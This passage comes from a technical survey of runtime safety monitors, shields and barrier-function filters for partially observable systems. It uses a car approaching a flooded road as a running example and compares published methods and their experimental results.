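Tracking every belief directly soon takes a lot of computation, because ten gates could produce 1,024 beliefs. The monitor can discard any belief that is a weighted average of others, since it can never have the highest risk. But Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states in which 2ⁿ beliefs remain after this pruning, which is more than a billion beliefs for 61 states. The monitor also can't safely keep only the beliefs that look most dangerous now, because in some models any belief could turn out to be the most dangerous after some sequence of further readings.

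Junges and colleagues avoid the list of beliefs by asking a single question about the whole history: what is the highest probability of harm, given these readings? This is a *conditional reachability* problem, and they solve it as follows:

1. Make a copy of the model's states for each reading, so that every state has a time attached.
2. After the last reading, add a step from each state to "harm", with a probability equal to that state's risk.
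3. Send every path that contradicts a reading back to the start.
4. Calculate the highest probability of eventually reaching "harm".

Sending a path back to the start has the same effect as discarding it and drawing again. In the flooded-road example with the gate open, suppose deep water counts as harm and the sensor has read "deep". The probability that the water is deep and the sensor reads "deep" is 0.09. The sensor reads "shallow" with probability 0.73, and those paths start again because they contradict the reading. The probability p of reaching harm therefore satisfies p = 0.09 + 0.73p, which gives p = 0.33, the same as the belief update.

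The method is faster because the solver picks the worst choice for each state at each time instead of listing every combination of choices. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of readings, but its memory use grows with the length of the history.

Junges and colleagues compared the methods on simulated planes and robots, with 50 random histories per model and a limit of one second per reading. The table shows how many histories each method processed up to 500 readings. For conditional reachability, they tried an exact solver and an iterative one that is usually faster.

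| Task | States in the model | Direct tracking | Conditional reachability, exact solver | Conditional reachability, iterative solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Landing, sensor with its own changing state | 41,820 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Robot with a draining battery | 90,145 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Avoiding a robot whose intended direction is hidden | 377,101 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
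| Avoiding a robot visible only at close range | 2,161 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

The size of the model mattered less than the number of states that could fit the readings. Direct tracking handled the largest model every time but failed on 49 of 50 histories in the smallest, where the other robot could be in many places while out of view. Conditional reachability was more reliable overall, but neither method was better in every case.

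The restarts make the calculation numerically difficult when the readings are improbable, because nearly every path then goes back to the start. This is a weakness in a safety monitor, since dangerous situations may well produce improbable readings.

Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, remove the restarts by asking whether the risk exceeds a chosen threshold λ. They calculate the highest possible value of

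P(harm and these readings) − λ × P(these readings).

If the result is positive, the risk is above λ. On the flooded road, a threshold of 0.3 gives 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.009, so the risk is above 0.3. A threshold of 0.35 gives −0.0045, so the risk is below 0.35. Trying more thresholds narrows this range as far as needed, but a monitor that only has to decide whether to raise an alarm needs just one. On models without loops, the time for each threshold grows in proportion to the model's size. In tests that included runtime monitoring, the method was up to several orders of magnitude faster than the one with restarts.

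### Learning the probabilities from data

Even where probabilities exist, engineers usually have to estimate them from a limited number of runs. Skurka and colleagues therefore learn an interval for each probability instead of a single value. Their monitor reports the highest risk under any model that fits within the intervals.

They judge the result against an *ideal monitor*, which has the true probabilities but receives only the readings. A monitor is *cautious* if its risk estimate is at least as high as the ideal monitor's for every possible sequence of readings. A cautious monitor can still miss a danger, because the ideal monitor's estimate can be low when the danger is present. For example, after a "shallow" reading, the ideal monitor puts the probability of deep water at 0.014, even when the water is deep.

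Skurka and colleagues prove that their monitor is cautious if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. For example, if the data put the share of deep floods between 0.05 and 0.2, the monitor uses 0.2 after a "deep" reading and reports a risk of 0.53, above the ideal monitor's 0.33. But if the true share were 0.3, the ideal estimate would be 0.66, and the monitor's 0.53 would be too low to be cautious.

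The learner starts with intervals that cover almost everything from 0 to 1, and narrows them with the formula

new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N),

where N is the number of times the runs visited a state, k is the number of times a particular transition followed, and n is the weight on the old bound. When the data fall outside the old interval, the learner uses a smaller n, so that the interval adjusts faster. With a starting interval of 0.05 to 0.95 and a weight of 10, ten deep floods in a hundred give a new interval of 0.095 to 0.177.

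The intervals converge on the true probabilities with unlimited data, but they may not contain the true values at every point along the way. In the same example, a thousand floods shrink the interval to a width of about 0.009, which is less than the typical random variation in the share of deep floods. If 85 of the thousand are deep, the interval runs from 0.085 to 0.094 and misses the true value of 0.1. The upper bound is too low about one time in five.

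The learned monitors were still mostly cautious in experiments. In one test, where a robot has to avoid another robot, a monitor that used a single estimate for each probability underestimated the risk for almost half of the histories, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. The difference is greatest in situations that rarely occur in the data, where the intervals stay wide and the risk estimate stays high, while a single estimate based on a handful of runs can be badly wrong.

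To save data, the learner looks for histories where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart and runs more simulations around them. On a larger version of the robot task, this cut the learning time from about 220 seconds to 110. The finished monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the version with single probabilities. The method worked poorly on the biggest models. Learning did not finish within 12 hours on one, and on another every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal.

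### Why a monitor needs to answer "unknown"

A monitor that can only report "safe" or "unsafe" must report one of them before it has useful evidence. At 60 metres from the flood, either report would be a guess. Reporting "unknown" lets the response policy do something else, such as slow down and take another reading.

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, derive this answer from a model of the system, which the monitor treats as an assumption. The monitor checks each run of the model that fits the readings against a requirement. The verdict is "true" if all of these runs meet the requirement, "false" if none does, and "unknown" if only some do. A fourth verdict, "out of model", means that no run fits the readings, so the assumption must be wrong.

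In the model with the kerb, the verdicts on the statement "the water is shallow" are:

| Reading | Depths that fit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Water, at 60 m | shallow and deep | unknown |
| Kerb visible, at 20 m | shallow | true |
| Kerb hidden, at 20 m | deep | false |
| Kerb visible, at 60 m | neither | out of model |

The assumption can also let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. Cimatti and colleagues simulated a factory line that adds one ingredient to a bottle at the first position and another at the second. Both must be in the bottle by the third position. A fault that no sensor detects can stop an ingredient from going in. In one run the fault occurred at step 4. The monitor with the model reported a violation at step 6, because a bottle that misses an ingredient never gets it later. A monitor without the model could not report the violation until step 10, when the bottle had reached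 the third position.

With a noisy sensor, this kind of monitor would always return "unknown", because both depths fit every reading. A monitor with a belief can use two thresholds, as van der Maas and Junges do. Suppose a risk below 0.02 counts as safe and one above 0.3 as unsafe. The flood's initial risk of 0.1 is then inconclusive. A "deep" reading changes the verdict to unsafe, and a "shallow" one changes it to safe. Van der Maas and Junges's monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, and both count as correct in the inconclusive range. A response policy could treat that range as a separate verdict.

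Learned monitors can produce something similar to a set of possible conditions. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) train a neural network to predict from noisy readings whether a system is about to become unsafe. They then score how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" fit each new case by comparing it with labelled examples. If both labels fit, the prediction is ambiguous, and if neither fits, the case is unlike the examples. A second classifier uses these scores to decide which predictions to reject.

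On six simulated systems, the better version of the monitor rejected about 9% of its predictions on average, including most of the wrong ones. For a pendulum, the monitor wrongly predicted safety 91 times, and the second classifier rejected 81 of those predictions, leaving ten dangerous cases accepted as safe.

The method assumes that the system follows fixed rules, with randomness only in the sensors. When Skurka and colleagues tried it on systems that behave randomly, its risk estimates were much less accurate than those of their interval models. Engineers need test data to determine whether any of these thresholds produces an acceptable number of false alarms.

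### When the true condition is missing from the model

All these monitors choose among the conditions their designers listed. If the true condition isn't listed, the probabilities still have to add up to 1, so the monitor divides all the probability among the wrong conditions. More readings can then make it more confident in a wrong answer.

Suppose the water is deep but covered with floating leaves, and the sensor registers the leaves as the road surface and reads "shallow" 95% of the time. The table compares the original two-condition model with one that includes leaf-covered deep water at a starting probability of 0.001, subtracted from the probability of shallow water. The errors are independent.

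| "Shallow" readings in a row | Probability of deep water, two conditions | Probability of deep water, leaf-covered water included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.000003 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0062 |

After five readings, the two-condition monitor puts the probability of deep water at about three in a million, which is nearly 800 times too low. In the fuller model, the probability falls for the first few readings and then rises, because leaf-covered water produces "shallow" even more reliably than shallow water does. A long run of "shallow" readings should therefore slightly raise the monitor's estimate of the probability of deep water, but this can happen only if someone included leaf-covered water among the possible conditions.

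The "out of model" verdict would not help here. It appears only when the readings are impossible under every listed condition, and ten "shallow" readings in a row are normal for shallow water. If a noisy sensor can give any reading under any condition, the verdict never appears. The belief support also fails here if the designers use the kerb model and something makes a kerb appear visible in deep water. The monitor then removes deep water from the set, and no later reading can bring it back.

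Interval models have the same limit. The proof that they give a cautious monitor assumes the learned model has the same states as the real system. Skurka and colleagues tested what happens without that assumption by withholding some of the system's variables from the learner. In most cases the monitor stayed cautious, but in a model of the game snakes and ladders it underestimated the risk for a significant number of histories. Wide intervals therefore don't reliably make up for missing variables.

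A monitor can also create the problem itself by deleting unlikely states to save time. Junges and colleagues give an example in which the monitor rounds a state's probability down from one quarter to zero. The next reading is possible only from that state, so the monitor treats what it has just observed as impossible. They also show that there is no upper limit on how far such pruning can move the estimated risk from the true risk.

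## Respond safely under every condition still possible

The most cautious response rule needs only the belief support. For each condition that the monitor has not ruled out, it takes the actions that would be safe if that condition held, and it allows only the actions that are safe in every case. These actions form the *common safe set*. Wan and colleagues write it as an intersection:

A_common(C) = ⋂ A(x), over all x in C,

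where C is the set of conditions still possible and A(x) is the set of actions that are safe under condition x.

On the flooded road with no traffic behind, the common safe set contains only stopping, because continuing is unsafe if the water is deep. If a visible kerb then rules out deep water, the set contains both stopping and continuing.

Ruling out a condition removes a requirement, so better information can enlarge the common safe set but never shrink it. In the running example, the noisy sensor never rules out either depth, so a monitor following the rule stops at every flood and incurs a penalty of 5 each time, although the water is shallow nine times in ten.

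Working out the set in advance also prevents a controller from gaining anything by retrying, because the monitor rejects every proposal outside that fixed set. Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of harm during the whole run is then at most Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside C and η is the probability that the safety proof made at design time fails. The bound holds for any controller, even a hostile one.

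To keep Γ small, C has to cover all the unknown quantities at once. If a monitor tracks 13 quantities with a separate 95% interval for each, and the errors are independent, all 13 are right only 51% of the time.

### Why the rule has to look ahead

An action can be safe now under every condition still possible, yet lead to a situation where no single action is safe under all of them. Suppose a car is approaching water at 18 m/s, and the monitor has narrowed the possibilities to two. Either the water is deep and the road behind is clear, or the water is shallow and another car is close behind. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² gives a close follower time to react but takes 54 metres to stop the car. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes only 23 metres but causes a collision if there is a close follower. If the car keeps its speed until it is less than 54 metres from the water, neither response is safe under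 both conditions.

| Distance to the water | Safe if deep, clear road behind | Safe if shallow, close follower | Common safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | drive on, brake gently, brake hard | drive on, brake gently | drive on, brake gently |
| 30 m | brake hard | drive on, brake gently | empty |

Driving on at 60 metres is unsafe. The car will still have a safe action at 30 metres in either case, but the action is different in each, and the car will have no way to determine which one to take.

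The monitor should therefore allow an action only if the common safe set will still contain an action at every later step, whatever the readings are. Under this stricter test, the car has to start braking gently before it is 54 metres from the water, unless a new reading first shows which condition the car faces.

### Shields for POMDPs

On a discrete model, a shield can do this lookahead in advance. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, used shields to protect agents that learn by trial and error. Their method works because exact probabilities don't matter when the aim is to avoid harm with certainty. A policy that achieves this from one belief also achieves it from any other belief with the same support, meaning the same set of states with positive probability, because it must already be safe from each of those states.

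One way to find the belief supports from which the agent can always avoid harm is to work backwards:

1. Mark every belief support that contains a harmful state as unsafe.
2. For each remaining support and each action, list the supports that could come next, one for each possible observation.
3. Cross out the action if any of those supports is unsafe.
4. If a support has no actions left, mark it as unsafe too.
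5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

The shield then allows only the actions that remain. Here is the result for the flooded road with the kerb, on a good surface with a clear road behind. As before, the car needs 23 metres to stop from "fast" (18 m/s) and about 6 metres from "slow" (9 m/s).

| Distance and speed | Depths still possible | Actions left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m, fast | deep | none |
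| 20 m, fast | shallow | continue |
| 20 m, slow | deep | stop |
| 20 m, slow | shallow | continue, stop |
| 40 m, fast | shallow, deep | slow down, stop |
| 60 m, fast | shallow, deep | keep speed, slow down, stop |

At 40 metres, the shield blocks "keep speed" but allows slowing down, which lets the car respond in time to either kerb reading. With a conclusive sensor and enough distance, a worst-case rule therefore lets the car approach a flood, find out the depth and drive through shallow water, rather than making it stop at every flood.

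A car that stops at 40 metres and waits forever also avoids harm, but it never reaches its destination. Carr and colleagues therefore require their shields to keep the agent where it can still reach its goal with probability one. An agent that keeps trying all the allowed actions eventually reaches its goal, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

The designers must know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the shield only has to avoid harm, the model can safely include transitions that never happen. If the shield also has to keep the goal reachable, the model's transitions must match the real ones exactly, because a transition that never happens could look like a route to the goal. Leaving out a real transition can break the guarantee in either case.

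The 2022 experiments used six grid worlds with 37 to 5,976 states, in which the agent had to avoid traps or moving robots, manage its fuel, intercept another robot or collect rocks. Computing each shield took 2 to 167 seconds. For one learning algorithm, the table gives the number of episodes out of 5,000 that had a safety violation, averaged over the six worlds.

| | During learning | After learning |
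|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros confirm the proof but don't test its main assumption, because the shields had a correct model of each simulated world. The shields' effect on learning is more informative. In a maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With one, it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it earned rewards it could learn from.

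The main obstacle is again the number of possible sets of states, which is about 137 billion even for the 37-state maze. The solver doesn't list them all, but the problem is still exponentially hard in the worst case.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the work of computing a shield by dividing the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid. The method computes a shield for each part, treating the states just over its border as end points. During operation, the agent may take only the actions that all the local shields allow.

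The table shows the largest version of each environment for which each method finished, among those with a listed number of states.

| Environment | Single shield | Local shields |
|---|---|---|
| Maze of traps | 257 states, 6,314 s | 401 states, 1,605 s |
| Rover with limited fuel | 1,201 states, 816 s | 4,609 states, 860 s |
| Evading a faster robot | 10,368 states, 1,510 s | 16,391 states, 1,609 s |
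| Intercepting a robot | 9,690 states, 1,861 s | 49,235 states, 4,601 s |

The paper claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but these environments are only about 1.6 to 5 times larger. The local method also finished a bigger version of the evasion task, but the paper doesn't give that version's total size.

Agents with local shields never violated the safety requirement. They succeeded in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, and both reached 95% afterwards. The researchers chose the divisions by hand. They proved that no action allowed by all the local shields leads to harm, but not that such an action always exists.

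### Barrier functions for continuous systems

Cars and drones move through a continuous range of positions and speeds, so designers cannot list the states one by one. A *control barrier function* replaces the list with a formula h(x), which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The safety filter allows a control input only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This limits how fast the system can use up its safety margin. The margin h may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to fall more slowly as it shrinks, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts in a safe state then stays in one.

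For example, suppose h is a car's distance d from the water, the filter can set the car's speed v directly, and α(h) = 0.3h. The distance falls at a rate of v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 0.3d. The car may drive at up to 18 m/s when it is 60 metres away, 9 m/s at 30 metres and 3 m/s at 10 metres.

This calculation assumes that the filter has the exact distance. If an estimate of 30 metres could be wrong by 5 metres either way, the speed has to be safe at every distance from 25 to 35 metres, so the limit falls to 7.5 m/s. The common safe set is never empty here, because the correction for a shorter distance is always a lower speed.

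Other systems may need opposite corrections in different states. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, give the example of an object that must stay between −1 and 1 on a line. It drifts away from the centre according to dx/dt = x + u, where u is the push from the controller. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, the condition is

1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0.

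The controller has to push left with u ≤ −0.575 at x = 0.8 and right with u ≥ 0.575 at x = −0.8. If the object could be at either position, no push satisfies both conditions. When the estimate is at the centre, no push is safe for every possible position once the possible error exceeds about 0.58.

*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) gives a method for finding an input that is safe for every possible state, when one exists. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated the method on a system with two state variables, each known to within 0.5. From several starting points, the controller applied a safe input at every step until it reached a region where no input was safe for every possible state, which is the same failure as driving on at 60 metres from the water.

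Their remedy is to keep the system out of that region with further barrier functions. For a system with one input, the safety condition has the form a(x) + b(x)u ≥ 0, where b(x) measures how the input affects h. A large enough positive input satisfies the condition in every possible state if b is positive in all of them, but if b is positive in some and negative in others, there may be no input that satisfies it in every state.

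The method adds a second barrier function that keeps the coefficient b above a small positive number. If the second function's coefficient can also change sign, the designers add a third function, and so on until they reach a coefficient that never changes sign. In the two-variable example, the second coefficient is always 2, so two functions are enough. The simulated system avoided both the unsafe states and the states with no common safe input, but it had to give up part of the original safe region.

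The proof covers systems with a single input of unlimited strength. Since a car's brakes have limited strength, the result doesn't directly apply to the flooded road.

All these calculations need a limit on the error in the estimate. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, design a controller that doesn't need to know that limit. They add a margin to the condition:

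dh/dt + α(h) ≥ γ₁y + γ₂y²,

where y is the size of the input's effect on h, and the designers choose the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. An error in the estimate makes the controller choose a slightly wrong input. If the input is wrong by at most e, dh/dt is at most ye lower than intended. The term γ₁y makes up for this as long as e ≤ γ₁, so the system stays in the original safe set.

For larger errors, the condition falls short by at most (e − γ₁)²/4γ₂. The system may then leave the safe set, but it stays within a somewhat larger one. Designers need a limit on the error to calculate the size of that larger set. Raising γ₁ and γ₂ doesn't always help, because a controller with very large margins reacts sharply to small changes in the estimate, which makes e larger.

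### Filtering actions or observations

A safety filter can also change the controller's observations. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares this approach with filtering actions, for delivery drones whose satellite positioning is unreliable. Each simulated episode had about 65 drones on crossing and merging routes. A learned policy, trained with accurate positions, kept them apart by telling each drone to slow down, hold its speed or speed up.

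They then added errors of up to 60 metres in each position coordinate and 2 m/s in speed, chosen to make the drones look further apart and less likely to collide. Both filters first calculated the most dangerous situation that fitted the readings, with each pair of drones as close together, and approaching each other as fast, as the assumed error allowed. The action filter used a barrier function to check the policy's action in that situation, and replaced the action if it failed the check. The observation filter gave the policy the worst-case positions and speeds, then carried out whatever action the policy chose.

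The action filter made no measurable difference to safety. The table shows the average number of near mid-air collisions (two drones coming within 100 metres of each other) per episode, with the observation filter set to assume 70% of the maximum error.

| Error, as a share of the maximum | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
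| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the result to the action filter's check looking only one second ahead, while the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. Overriding a single action could disrupt that sequence. The check also assumes that the other drone holds its speed. A lack of safe actions doesn't explain the result, because the filter almost always had an action that passed its check. Assuming the maximum error made the filter override nearly every action when the real errors were small, and this still didn't improve safety.

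The comparison doesn't show that filtering actions is generally worse. The researchers designed the barrier function by hand, added it to a policy trained without it, and gave it only three actions to choose from. They also point out that an action filter can have a safety proof that doesn't depend on the policy, and a regulator may require such a proof. The safety of an observation filter depends on how the policy responds to the filtered observations.

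Giving the policy the worst case also requires a single condition that is worst for every action. For two drones, being closer together is more dangerous in nearly every respect. On the flooded road with a clear road behind, the filter could similarly give the planner deep water as the worst case. But if another vehicle may be following closely, deep water is the worst case for driving on and a close follower is the worst case for stopping, so the monitor has to compare the actions across all the conditions.

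### The cost of caution

The strongest objection to worst-case rules is that they ignore how likely each condition is. At the flood, one flood in ten is deep and driving into it causes a loss of 100, so continuing causes an average loss of 10. Stopping causes a loss of 5, so without further evidence it is the better choice even for someone who cares only about the average. If just one flood in a thousand were deep, continuing would cause an average loss of 0.1, but the rule would still require stopping, with its loss of 5.

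Caution can also prevent a system from doing its job. In the 2022 grid world with a fuel-limited rover, the shield made the agent return to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out. In very short episodes, an agent without a shield did better. It often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking running out of fuel, while the shielded agent never reached it. In a corridor simulation from the 2025 barrier-function paper, a robot with large margins and a small estimation error stayed near the middle and barely followed its path.

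Too much caution may even reduce safety, because an unnecessary response can itself create danger. When positioning was accurate, Zongo and Wei's observation filter raised the number of near mid-air collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, though that is only about six more in 100 episodes.

One reply is that much of this excess caution comes from poor information, and designers can reduce it without accepting more risk. They can add a sensor that rules out some conditions, or restrict where the system operates so that others never arise. They can also adjust the safety margin as the uncertainty changes.

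In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues tested adjustable margins on a tracked robot that estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors. The robot had to follow a winding path around two obstacles on a raised platform.

| Safety margin | Result | Time off the path |
|---|---|---|
| None | fell off the platform and tipped over | 26.0 s |
| Fixed | safe | 35.8 s |
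| Larger near the edge of the safe area | violated the safety limit | 26.3 s |
| Adjusted to the current uncertainty | safe | 16.6 s |

To adjust the margin, the controller samples possible positions around its estimate and calculates how much its command would change at each. It then chooses the values of γ₁ and γ₂ that should keep the robot closest to the original safe set. This took about 13 milliseconds per step, within the 20 available. The margin that depended only on distance to the edge worked in simulation but failed on the real robot because it didn't respond when the position estimate became less certain.

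The adjusted margin more than halved the time spent off the path compared with the fixed margin. It doesn't give an absolute guarantee, because it relies on a limited number of samples and on a region that should contain the true position 95% of the time.

Caution is also easier to justify when nobody can supply reliable probabilities. If a shield allows only actions that are safe under every listed condition, underestimating how common deep water is cannot make it fail. It can still fail if the list is incomplete, as with the leaf-covered water.

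When a violation is unfortunate but not dangerous, designers can train with a strict shield and then remove it. In the 2022 experiments, phasing out the shield resulted in few violations. Removing the shield would not be acceptable for a car that might drive into deep water.

### When the common safe set is empty

If the common safe set is empty, Wan and colleagues' method switches to a separate fallback. They distinguish the fallback from the ordinary actions because any ordinary action that was safe under every condition would already be in the set. The fallback can be a whole manoeuvre, such as braking gently while moving onto the hard shoulder, with its own controller and proof of safety.

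That proof has to cover every condition still possible at the moment of handover, so the monitor cannot wait until it runs out of ordinary actions to look for a fallback. Wan and colleagues count an ordinary action as safe only if the fallback will still work after it. On the road with a possible close follower, a fallback that needs 54 metres to stop the car is useless once the car is 30 metres from the water.

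Some filters have no such fallback. When no action satisfies the barrier condition, Zongo and Wei's action filter picks the one that violates it least. The drone can still act, but the barrier function no longer guarantees its safety.

If the car is already 30 metres from the water, with no proven fallback and no time for another reading, every response could cause harm under some condition. The monitor cannot use the belief support to choose between them, because the support doesn't include the probability of each condition or the severity of the harm.

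## Accept a limited risk when no response is safe under all conditions

When the car is already 30 metres from the water, every response could cause harm. Suppose its belief assigns a probability of 0.2 to deep water with a clear road behind, and 0.8 to shallow water with another car close behind. Driving on has a loss of 100 if the water is deep and 0 if it is shallow. Braking hard has a loss of 5 if the road behind is clear and 60 if another car is close.

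Driving on then has an average loss of 20, compared with 49 for braking hard, so it is the better choice on average even though the car ends up in deep water one time in five. Braking hard has the lower average loss once the probability of deep water passes 0.39. Comparing averages is only one of several common decision rules, and the others can lead to a different choice from the same belief.

### Four decision rules

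Write b(x) for the probability that the belief gives to condition x, and L(x, a) for the loss from action a under that condition.

- *Least expected loss*: choose the action with the smallest Σ b(x) L(x, a), summed over all conditions.
- *A limit on the probability of harm*: allow an action only if Σ b(x) ≤ δ, summed over the conditions in which the action causes harm.
- *A limit on conditional value at risk* (CVaR): allow an action only if its average loss in the worst share 1 − β of outcomes is at most c.
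- *Best worst case over a set of models*: choose the policy π with the smallest maxᵢ Eᵢ[loss of π], where Eᵢ is the average under model i.

In the running example, the road behind is clear and the car can still stop. If the probability of deep water is p, continuing has an expected loss of 100p and stopping loses 5, so continuing has the lower expected loss when p is below 0.05. To minimise expected loss, the car should stop at the initial p of 0.1 and continue after one "shallow" reading lowers p to 0.014. A harm limit of 0.005 would still forbid continuing at that point.

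CVaR has the formula

CVaR_β(Z) = min over η of { η + E[max(Z − η, 0)] / (1 − β) },

where Z is the loss. The best η is the loss that separates the worst outcomes from the rest. Out of a thousand cars that continue after one "shallow" reading, about 14 enter deep water. The worst 5% of outcomes are those 14 losses of 100 and 36 losses of zero, which average about 27. If β is 0, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as β approaches 1 it approaches the worst possible loss.

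The table applies these rules after one "shallow" reading and after two with independent errors. The CVaR limit of 10 is another invented number.

| Rule | Figure for continuing, one reading | Continue? | Figure for continuing, two readings | Continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least expected loss (stopping loses 5) | 1.4 | yes | 0.17 | yes |
| Probability of harm at most 0.005 | 0.014 | no | 0.0017 | yes |
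| Average of the worst 5% at most 10 | 27 | no | 3.5 | yes |

The probability of deep water is 0.1 when the upstream floodgate is open and 0.02 when it is shut. Without an extra reading, continuing has an expected loss of 10 with the gate open and 2 with it shut. Taking the worst case over models means comparing the 10 with the loss of 5 for stopping, so the car stops.

### What the rules assume about costs and probabilities

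Choosing the action with the least expected loss requires putting every harm on one scale. The running example treats one drive into deep water as equal to 20 needless stops. If someone might drown and the designers raise the loss for that drive to 1,000, the threshold for continuing falls from 0.05 to 0.005, which equals the harm limit. So when only one of two actions is risky, a harm limit implies a relative weight for the harm, even if nobody has stated one.

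The rules differ more when harms vary in severity, because a limit on the probability of harm counts a stalled engine the same as a drowned passenger. Raising the loss in deep water from 100 to 1,000 leaves the probability of harm at 0.014 but raises the CVaR from 27 to 274.

A limit can also rule out every action. For the car 30 metres from the water, the probability of harm is 0.2 if it drives on and 0.8 if it brakes hard, so a limit of 0.005 rules out both. The designers then need another rule for choosing between them. They can rank the actions by expected loss, however bad they all are.

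Expected loss, harm limits and CVaR all need a prior, the probability of each condition before any readings. The prior often doesn't have to be exact. With one reading from the noisy sensor, minimizing expected loss gives the same policy (continue after "shallow", stop after "deep") for any prior probability of deep water between about 0.012 and 0.296. But the harm limit of 0.005 allows continuing after one "shallow" reading only if that probability is below 0.039.

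The choice of response also depends on the sensor's error rates. If the sensor missed deep water four times in ten instead of one in ten, the probability of deep water after a "shallow" reading would be 0.053, and stopping would have the least expected loss.

### Safety filters that act on the belief

The barrier functions in the previous section kept a system safe in every state within an error limit, whereas a *belief barrier function* keeps it safe with a chosen probability. The belief usually consists of thousands of sampled states, called particles, and the filter must keep all but a small share of them safe.

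Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, built such a filter for robots that don't know how many objects are around them. At every moment, the probability that any object is in the unsafe region must be at most τ. They treat the objects as independent and their number as a Poisson variable, so the probability that the region is empty is e^(−Λ), where Λ is the expected number of objects in it. The requirement becomes

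Λ ≤ ln(1/(1 − τ)).

Suppose 3,000 particles represent an expected four objects, so each particle counts as 1/750 of an object. At most 7 particles may be in the unsafe region when τ = 0.01, and at most 167 when τ = 0.2.

In one test, a robot had to keep four moving objects in its field of view while another controller tried to hold it at its starting position. The comparison filters used the same particles but reduced them to one estimated state per object.

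| Filter | Unsafe runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Average state for each object | 49 |
| Most likely state for each object | 31 |
| Whole belief, risk level 0.2 | 5 |
| Whole belief, risk level 0.01 | 0 |

Using the whole belief took about 1.7 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 for a single estimate. In separate obstacle-avoidance tests, collisions occurred in at most 1% of runs with the belief filter and in 19% to 64% of runs with a filter based on the latest sensor points. The second filter also ignored the obstacles' movement, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the belief alone.

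A new measurement can put particles in the unsafe region before the robot can move, for example when an object comes out from behind another. Han and colleagues allow for this by running the filter at a stricter risk level than the one required. With a required level of 0.05 and an internal level of 0.01, Λ can jump by 0.041 without breaking the requirement. The robot must then return to the stricter level before the next measurement, but the controller doesn't ensure that it does.

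### From one decision to a whole journey

A limit that holds at every moment, or for every decision, can still permit a large total risk. If a car meets ten floods on a journey and accepts a probability of harm of 0.005 at each, the probability of harm over the whole journey can reach, but not exceed, the sum of the ten limits, 0.05. It is 0.049 if the failures are independent, and could be as low as 0.005 if they all have the same cause, such as a badly calibrated sensor.

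To keep the risk for the whole journey within 0.005, the designers could allow 0.0005 per flood. The car would then need three "shallow" readings in a row to continue, instead of two. They could also divide the 0.005 unevenly, allowing more risk at floods where stopping would have especially bad consequences.

The risk also depends on when the monitor calculates it. Before the reading, a policy of continuing only if the reading is "shallow" has a 0.01 probability of taking the car into deep water. After a "shallow" reading, the probability is 0.014. A limit of 0.012 would therefore permit the policy before the reading but forbid continuing after it.

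Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, designed a belief barrier function for a limit on a whole mission. For each particle, the filter records the smallest safety margin since the last measurement. It then chooses inputs that keep a share of at least 1 − δ of the particles safe throughout the interval between measurements. Over M intervals, the probability of staying safe is at least (1 − δ)^M. To hold the mission's total risk to δ_mission, the designers set

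δ = 1 − (1 − δ_mission)^(1/M).

A 20-second mission with five measurements a second has 100 measurements, so a total limit of 0.01 makes δ about 0.0001. The statistical method behind the guarantee then needs at least (1 − δ)/δ particles, or about 10,000. An hour-long mission with the same measurement rate and total limit would need about 1.8 million, so the method suits short missions better than long drives.

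The guarantee also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, that the filter always finds an input that meets its constraints, and that a new measurement never moves too many particles to the unsafe side. Vahs and colleagues did not see a measurement do this in their tests, but they don't prove that it can't.

### When the unknown quantity stays fixed

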